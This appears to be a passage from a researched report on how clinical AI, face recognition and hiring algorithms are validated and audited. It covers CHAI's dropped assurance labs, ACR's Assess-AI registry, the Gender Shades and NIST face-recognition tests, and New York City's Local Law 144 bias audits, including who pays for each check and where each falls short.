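Republican members of Congress raised similar concerns about the FDA's involvement in June 2024. Two senior health officials who were non-voting members of CHAI's board left it the following month. In October 2025, under the Trump administration, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the previous administration of handing a regulator's duties to the companies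 that stood to profit. They also wrote that "we will not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

Their piece overstates CHAI's power. CHAI could not stop anyone from selling software and had no working network of labs. Still, small firms had reason to worry even without a legal requirement, because a hospital might have treated a missing CHAI report as a reason not to buy, especially when federal officials were praising the scheme.

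### What became of the plan

CHAI had dropped the labs before that attack. Anderson said they collapsed at the beginning of 2025 because doctors and nurses turned out to care more about monitoring after deployment than about tests before purchase. CHAI announced the change only in June 2025, when Anderson described it as a matter of "naming conventions".

One arrangement close to the original idea opened in 2025. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, runs developers' heart failure models on records from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. It does this in a secure computing environment that hides the records from the developer and the model from the schools. The developer pays a price based on how much data it needs, how long it needs the data, and how complex its model is. The developer also decides whether and when to publish the result in CHAI's registry,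 according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. Mount Sinai is an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

BeeKeeperAI launched with no models to test and none in the pipeline. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said that some start-ups were not ready and that for others already selling a product, another validation "could create waves for them". A developer with a product on the market could lose sales after a bad result, and under these terms it does not have to order the test.

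CHAI then turned to certifying companies that help hospitals manage their AI, but in February 2026 it told them to stop calling themselves certified. It now lists such companies in a Partner Program. CHAI's 2026 announcements concern playbooks for hospitals, a cybersecurity group and help for public health agencies, and none of the headlines mentions a laboratory. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began offering a voluntary AI certification in June 2026 that fits with CHAI's playbooks and includes standards for monitoring, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a lab for cardiovascular models, similar to CHAI's plan but smaller.

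In December 2026, Anderson discussed state "sandboxes", supervised settings for trying out new products, as a possible source of evidence that AI tools work. He called the lack of such evidence the industry's biggest obstacle, according to Hughes (2026) in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. Three years earlier, his organisation had proposed the labs to supply it.

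### A registry that hospitals pay for themselves

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, has had more success with a narrower scheme. Its Assess-AI registry, launched in November 2024, monitors software that reads medical images in everyday use. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a site pays $1,500 to $12,500, depending on how many radiologists and imaging locations it has, plus a one-time $500 if it is new to ACR's registries. The top fee is close to the cost of one Stanford audit, and the fee does not rise with the number of AI products.

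Each site installs free software that collects technical details of the scan, the AI's result, patient demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. The site removes identifying details, except the scan date, before sending any data. A language model then extracts the finding from each report, such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. The registry compares that finding with the AI's result and shows the site how often the two agree, alongside national figures and those of similar facilities.

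Agreement with radiologists is an imperfect test of accuracy because radiologists can be wrong, and the college itself calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth". Suppose that 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. Radiologists report 46 of them, and the AI flags 40, all among the 46. The registry would calculate that the AI caught 40 of 46 cases, or 87%, when it caught 40 of 50, or 80%. The four bleeds that both missed would count as agreement. Radiologists who see the AI's result before writing their reports may also repeat its mistakes. Even so, a sudden fall in agreement after a software update would be a useful warning, and few small hospitals could produce one themselves.

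Participating sites receive the reports, but no public listing shows which product performed worst. Developers can also use the registry, according to Fox's *American College of Radiology launches AI quality registry*. Radiology Business' *Monitoring, reimbursement and transparency* reports that the college has asked the White House to support national registries such as its own as part of AI oversight. The college would benefit from that support because more hospitals would have reason to pay its fees.

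Other groups mostly share advice. The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN), which Microsoft launched with a group of large health systems in 2024, helps members measure the outcomes of their AI tools and exchange what they learn. Duke Health's *Partnerships & Collaborations* describes it as the practical complement to CHAI's work on policy and best practice. The Health AI Partnership, another group with Duke at its centre, publishes guidance on choosing and monitoring AI. This guidance can save a hospital from designing its own procedures, but the hospital still has to find the staff and records to carry them out.

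| Arrangement | Who pays for the test | Whose patient data | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's labs, as planned | Never settled | The labs', from their own regions | Everyone, through a registry |
| BeeKeeperAI | Developer | Two medical schools' | Developer, which may publish |
| Assess-AI | Participating site | The site's own | The site, with averages from others |

### What the FDA requires after approval

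Federal rules leave much of the checking to hospitals. The FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, including some software that advises doctors, but many administrative and note-writing tools fall outside its authority (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026, *AI Safety in Health Systems*). The FDA reviews regulated software before sale and reviews certain changes afterwards. If it approves a developer's plan for future updates, the developer can make those updates without a new application.

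Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, along with certain malfunctions. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. The FDA can order manufacturers of some higher-risk devices to run follow-up studies at their own expense. But no general rule requires an independent team to retest every AI device on new patients, and a hospital that chooses to retest one normally has to pay for it.

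Reports of harm are a poor substitute for such tests. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often cannot tell that a hospital used AI in their care, so they are unlikely to report it as a cause. Staff may also miss the connection, because a patient whose sepsis the software failed to flag looks like any other patient with a late diagnosis. Only a comparison across many patients would show a pattern.

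Health officials accept that the gap exists. Thomas Keane, the national coordinator for health IT, has said he believes the administration can work out how to monitor AI after deployment (Fierce Healthcare, *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*). The administration's AI plan also proposes sandboxes where companies could test products quickly if they agreed to share data openly (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*).

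### Grants and philanthropy

Some public money funds better methods for checking clinical AI. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, set up PRECISE-AI to develop tools that detect when a clinical model's performance declines and help correct it. If the tools work, they could lower the cost of every later check. But a research programme does not give hospitals a permanent budget for running them.

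The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit backed by philanthropy, assesses digital health products and publishes its conclusions. It does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews. In October 2026 it released a plan to encourage useful clinical AI through changes to evidence, insurance coverage, payment and delivery of care (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*). If insurers paid for a tool only after seeing independent results, its developer would lose money by avoiding a test.

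Investors have put far more money into building clinical AI than hospitals have put into shared validation. Cadence, a company that manages chronic illness, raised $100 million in June 2026 to automate care with AI, according to PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026). That is 80 times the $1.25 million pledge to CHAI.

### Sharing costs without sharing results

A consortium can stop free-riding by giving results only to those who pay. Assess-AI gives a hospital a report on its own software only if it joins, and each new member makes the national comparison more useful for the existing ones. But hospitals outside the registry, and patients, learn nothing about which products work. CHAI never resolved this conflict. While Anderson promised report cards for everyone, CHAI announced in March 2024 that membership dues would buy access to its lab guide and registry. If the registry was free to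 read, hospitals had less reason to pay the dues.

Members in Las Vegas also suggested that ten or so wealthy health systems do the first validations and publish them for the whole country. This could work if each system gained enough from the results to cover its share of the cost. But the systems would probably choose products they use themselves, and they would need to pay again after each major update. Any of them could also drop out once it had the answer it wanted.

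The technology companies Microsoft and Amazon both left CHAI in 2025. Fierce Healthcare reports that they left after the officials' attack, but OR Manager (2025) reports that Amazon had already left that summer. Anderson said that no hospitals or other care providers left over the dispute.

The companies that remain give CHAI a conflict of interest. Industry makes up 75% of its membership, according to CHAI's *Who we are*. Some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that are secret. CHAI earns more when these start-ups sell more, so it has a reason to avoid publishing bad news about them.

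Letting developers decide what to publish also skews the registry toward good results. If 20 developers have their models tested and the eight whose models do badly don't publish, a hospital browsing the registry sees only 12 good results. It cannot tell whether a missing product failed or was never tested, so developers with poor products lose little by withholding their results. Requiring developers to publish every completed test would fix this, but if testing is voluntary, some would then avoid it.

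Even with a complete public registry, hospitals would still need to check models locally. BeeKeeperAI's service cannot test a model on the buying hospital's own records, and results from large city hospitals may not hold in a rural clinic. In the earlier free-rider calculation, a group gains little when the local work costs nearly as much as it is worth. Assess-AI avoids this problem by automating the local work, which is possible because radiologists already write a report on each scan, and that report provides a label at no extra cost. Few other kinds of clinical AI have a ready-made answer to compare against. To build a similar registry for sepsis, for example, hospitals would first have to agree on when sepsis begins.

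## Face recognition: from a student's audit to a government test programme

Unlike sepsis records, photographs of faces come with a clear right answer, because two pictures either show the same person or they don't. Anyone with labelled pictures can therefore check a program's answers. In 2017 a student ran such a test with 1,270 photographs from public websites. The US government runs its own tests on millions of mugshots, visa photographs and border images that no student could obtain.

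The student's audit tested face classification, which estimates a trait such as sex or age from a single photograph. The government programme mainly tests face recognition, which either compares two photographs, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or searches a database for a face, as when police look for a suspect.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried her own profile picture on four face analysis demos. Two found no face and two got her sex wrong, as she recounts on the project's web page (MIT Media Lab, *Gender Shades*). To learn whether such programs failed other people too, she and Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018, *Gender Shades*).

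Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women. In one US government set, they made up 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. Three people labelled each portrait by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. She used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

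In April and May 2017 they sent the portraits to the three programs and counted the wrong answers. They had only black-box access.

| Share of faces given the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

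IBM's program got the sex wrong for about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Its overall accuracy was 88%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not have known about the difference.

The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. To check, the researchers looked at the 437 South Africans separately, because their portraits were sharp and included both light and dark skin. In this group, Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 24% of them. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

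The published audit names no funder. It grew out of Buolamwini's master's thesis, *Gender shades* (2017). An automated podcast summary by StationLM mentions a research assistantship under her adviser, Ethan Zuckerman, so MIT was probably paying her. There were few other costs, because the portraits were free and the companies offered public access to their programs. At a minute per face, one person could label the whole set in about 21 hours.

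Gebru was at Stanford when the work was done, according to MIT News. By the time the paper came out, she was working at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies tested.

### Did naming the companies help?

In December 2017 Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported them. IBM replied that it had already spent nine months on a new version with different training data. Microsoft said it was improving its accuracy. Face++ had not answered by early February. All three released new versions within just over six months of hearing from her.

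In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not covered. For each program, they compared the error rates of the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
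|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Amazon's program performed in 2018 much as IBM's and Face++'s had in 2017, before they were publicly named. This suggests that public naming worked but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. IBM had begun work on a replacement for its program before it saw the results. The researchers also never gave the companies the portraits, but the paper contained enough detail for the companies to reassemble the set, and a program tuned to those faces might do worse on others.

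### Wrong task, wrong threshold, old version

Amazon objected the day after the follow-up appeared. Matt Wood, who managed AI at its cloud division, AWS, wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested classification and drawn conclusions about recognition, a separate feature of Amazon's product. Buolamwini had argued when the first paper came out that both tasks use the same data-centric techniques. Wood was right that an error rate measured on one task does not apply to the other. The government's testers later made the same complaint about press coverage, though they then found large differences between groups in recognition too.

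Wood also objected that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold, the score below which a user ignores a program's answers. Amazon told police to use 99%. IBM had made a similar point after rerunning the audit itself. In its rerun, the new version of its program misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, used the difference to criticise the research, although it attributed the higher figure to the first audit.

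Raji and Buolamwini replied that IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence, while they had counted every answer, taking whichever label scored higher. Both figures can be correct, but IBM's leaves out the uncertain cases, and in the 2017 test its program's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women. Suppose a program classifies 100 women. Its answers for 60 of them meet the threshold, and two of those are wrong. Of the other 40 answers, 15 are wrong. The error rate is 3% if only the answers that meet the threshold count and 17% if all of them do. A user needs to know both rates and that the program had no confident answer for 40 women. Microsoft and Face++ gave outsiders no confidence scores in 2017, so outsiders could not have applied a threshold to their answers.

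Amazon's last objection was that the test used an outdated version of its software. The company had updated the software in November 2018, after the test and before publication. Any academic audit that waits months for publication is open to the same objection. Wood reported that the new version showed no significant difference between ethnic groups on more than 12,000 images, but Amazon had picked those images and run the test itself, so this was not external validation. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, 26 researchers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, published a rebuttal of Amazon's response and asked the company to stop selling the product to police.

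### How the government test works

By then, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had been testing face recognition for about two decades. Developers volunteer their software. They sign an agreement, adapt the software to an interface that NIST publishes, run it through a validation package, encrypt it and send NIST a link. NIST runs the software on images the developers have never seen and publishes the results with the developers' names.

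Because the images stay secret, a developer cannot keep adjusting its program until it passes. In 2018 the images included visa photographs, mugshots, selfies, webcam images, photographs taken "in the wild" and child exploitation photographs, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Most outsiders could not legally possess the child exploitation photographs.

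Taxpayers pay for the testing. NIST's page for its video test, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, states that participation is free and open to developers worldwide. Developers pay to prepare their own software, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* agreement bars them from asking for compensation. The agreement also bars claims against the programme's "sponsors" and "supporters", so NIST is probably not the only contributor, but it does not specify how the costs are divided. Other parts of government also contribute images. For example, the mugshots in one NIST study came from an FBI database.

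Developers have a commercial reason to volunteer for NIST's tests. Many public and private buyers expect a NIST result, and some contracts require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. The Coalition for Health AI could not offer developers as strong an incentive to use its planned laboratories.

The programme is still running in 2026. NIST has split it into separate tests for recognition and face analysis, and developers may submit new software to the main tests every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025). NIST paused the tests in 2025 to upgrade its computer systems, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported, but new results have since appeared. In January 2026 a program from Entrust ranked 178th at matching visa photographs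 to border photographs, up from 289th for its predecessor. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised top results in database searches. One of those tests used a database of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

### The 2019 study of race, sex and age

NIST also looked for the kind of gap that Gender Shades had found. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, photographs from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and photographs of travellers entering the country. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so for the other images the researchers used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance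 immigration.

They counted two kinds of error separately. A false positive matches pictures of two different people, and a false negative fails to match two pictures of the same person. On a phone's lock screen, a false negative is a nuisance, but a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive can lead to a false accusation.

False positive rates, which measure how often a program wrongly matches two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the immigration photographs, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which points to training data as a likely cause of the differences. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

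False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and they depended heavily on image quality. In mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, Black and white people had the lowest rates. In lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates.

Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that Black women had higher false positive rates in searches of the FBI's 1.6 million mugshots. But some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. The Security Industry Association emphasised this finding in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, arguing that it called claims of inherent bias into question. The finding does show that a developer can avoid the problem, but that doesn't help a person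 whom police search for with one of the other algorithms.

Grother and colleagues also explain why thresholds caused so much confusion. Nearly all systems in use apply one fixed threshold to everyone, but many academic studies adjust the threshold until each group has the same false positive rate, then compare the false negatives. This hides the difference in false positives, which is the larger of the two.

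### What public money changed

NIST tested about 6,700 times as many people as Gender Shades did, and 63 times as many programs. It can repeat the test every few months with the same methods, which university researchers struggled to do for the Epic sepsis model. It also has images that researchers could not buy with a grant.

But NIST tests only what developers send. Wood wrote that customers use Amazon's recognition service over the internet and that nobody can download it for testing elsewhere, so it did not fit NIST's procedure. Buolamwini and Raji could test it without Amazon's agreement by using it as any paying software developer would, which also lowered their legal risk. Companies can end this kind of access, as IBM did when it left the face recognition market in June 2020 and shut the interface the researchers had used. Nobody can now repeat the IBM half of the comparison.

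NIST's testing also tends to leave out older software. When NIST acquires a new set of images, it normally runs only each developer's two most recent algorithms on them, according to its FAQ for developers. A police force still using an earlier version would have to rely on an archived report.

Both methods raise the question of whose faces to use. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that an audit of face recognition can harm the people it is meant to protect, because the data are sensitive. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this. NIST used photographs taken for visas, border checks or arrests.

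### The algorithm and the system in use

Strictly speaking, much of NIST's work is not validation after deployment. Grother and colleagues describe the algorithms it tested as prototypes that were not necessarily on sale as finished products. A system used by a police force also includes cameras, a list of wanted people, a match threshold and officers who decide whether to believe a match.

In some investigations the threshold doesn't apply, because the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces 50 wrong faces, and the result depends on the person reviewing them. Grother and colleagues didn't study human review. But the FBI's rules for its own system require a trained officer to compare the faces and forbid arrests based on the search result alone, according to the Congressional Research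 Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

Between May 2017 and March 2018, South Wales Police stored the faces of more than 2,400 innocent people whom its deployed face recognition system had misidentified. The force reported that 91% of its matches were wrong, according to *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), which drew on a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Together, these figures imply about 240 correct matches.

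An accurate algorithm can still produce mostly wrong alerts. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on a watch list. The system spots 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else, or about 200 people. That false positive rate would look excellent in a laboratory report, but about 92% of the alerts on the street would be wrong. The share of wrong alerts depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which a test of submitted code cannot measure.

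The South Wales figures were the force's own count, not an independent test, and they could not include wanted people whom the system missed. A study backed by the US Department of Homeland Security, which Buolamwini cites, came closer to an outside test of complete systems. The 11 commercial systems it tested were less accurate and slower for people with darker skin.

Grother and colleagues advise operators to measure a system's accuracy on their own images, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. The operator would have to pay for this, and in 2019 no US rule required police or private operators to do it or to publish the results. In May 2019, lawyers for 134 tenants in Brooklyn opposed their landlord's plan to install a face recognition lock. More than 90% of the residents were people of colour, and the landlord had not asked the supplier, StoneLock, how well the lock worked for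 different groups. StoneLock had told the tenants that 40% of the Fortune 100 companies used its technology.

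## New York City makes employers buy bias audits

New York City requires employers to obtain a yearly audit of some of the software they use to screen job applicants, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

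The law provides no public money for the audits. An employer can hire an auditor or rely on an audit commissioned by the software's vendor. If there is no valid audit, the employer, not the vendor, is liable, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor and doesn't need the city's approval, so the auditor still risks losing a client by being candid.

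### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people who have applied for a job or are being considered for promotion. Software that only looks for potential applicants is exempt. The job must be based in a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's 2023 rule, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. It wouldn't apply if the employer weighted all three equally and never let the score overrule the other two. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and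 Wright and colleagues note that the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that decision.

Before using a covered tool, the employer must post on its website a summary of an audit less than a year old. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. An applicant can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

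### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, and its impact ratio is:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. They don't have to check age or disability.

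US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York City adopted the formula without the threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 must publish that figure but can keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 requires no particular action after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

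If a tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and five women, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. Employers set their own cut-offs, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median for this reason.

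The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Picking people by lottery would produce a ratio close to 1 for every large group. The audit is therefore much narrower than the hospital studies of Epic's sepsis model, which compared predictions with what happened to patients.

Differences between groups can disappear in an overall figure. At a public employment agency in Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, so a check of those totals would have found no significant disparity. *Applied and Filtered* examined the stages in between and found five disparities, including shortlisting ratios of 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones.

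### Auditors depend on their clients' records

An auditor normally works from the tool's past results, which the employer or vendor supplies. The client can limit these results to certain years or regions if the published summary explains why. The rules don't specify how much access the auditor gets to the software or what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

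Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

They calculated how much applicants of unknown group could change a group's selection rate. Suppose a tool selected *k* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between *k* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). For example, if the tool selected 45 of 100 known women and 50% of men, the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the women's true rate could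 be anywhere from 30% to 63%. At 30%, the ratio would be 0.6.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

Vendors can also pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling spreads the cost, which the hospitals found hard to arrange, and gives small employers enough applicants for a meaningful test. But it can hide one employer's bad results. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth selects 50 men and 25 women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 475 ÷ 500, or 0.95, and all ten can publish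 it, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue. The law allows employers to pool their data, which could explain the match, but the reports did not show how much of the data came from each company.

An auditor may use invented records if there are too few real ones, and 16% of the reports were based on them. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group about the same rate whatever the tool does, so these audits cannot detect bias.

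### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for bias audits as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers verified what they found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

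| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

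Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

### How a bad result can stay private

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that, in their experience, many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that mark. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

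Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. A good share of audits can include a low ratio even if very few ratios are low overall, because an audit that covers every category reports 23 ratios.

Publishing a low ratio carries a legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* that published results could expose employers to discrimination suits. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise a client not to publish and to risk the city's fine, which could cost less than a federal case.

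An employer can also legally avoid publishing a bad audit. Employers only have to publish if they use the tool, so one that gets a bad result before first using it can abandon the tool and post nothing. An employer already using the tool can stop when a bad new audit arrives. It must keep the old summary online for six months after it last used the tool, but it doesn't seem to have to post the new one. If the tool was biased, dropping it helps that employer's applicants, but the vendor can keep selling it and applicants elsewhere don't learn about the result.

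An employer that keeps the tool could hire a second auditor and publish the new audit instead, since the law requires only the most recent one to be public. How often this happens is unclear. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. The employer didn't reply when they asked.

### The state reviews the city's enforcement

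The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave a score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

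The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the results were posted. The department had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so both reviews covered only employers that had published something.

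Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised to route complaints properly, track them, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

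Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively.

The department has since gained money and staff. In 2026 Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded its budget. The department now has a research and analytics division and has made algorithmic decisions one of its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them, and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department could use subpoenas to ask employers how they weigh a tool's score, which could settle the question that stopped the Cornell researchers.

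### A market for auditors and a first public record

The law created demand for a new service. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas, another audit firm, built to automate the calculations. Automation could lower the price of an audit, but it doesn't fix missing or selective data.

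The law also created a public record. Employers must disclose how many applicants were of unknown race or sex and where the data came from, which *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) counts in the law's favour. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how far the ratios might be wrong only because some employers had published the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown.

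Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its best chance of changing anything is inside companies. To comply, an employer has to find out what its tools do, measure the results and decide whether it needs the tools. As a sign of this, they point to employers that say they have stopped using such tools in New York. It is harder to know whether applicants benefit, because the human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and no law makes employers audit the recruiters.

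The city keeps no central collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, and the Cornell students worked for extra course credit. Foundations, including the Omidyar Network, helped fund the Cornell study. Employers and vendors paid for the audits, but universities, donors and the ACLU did or funded much of the work of checking them.

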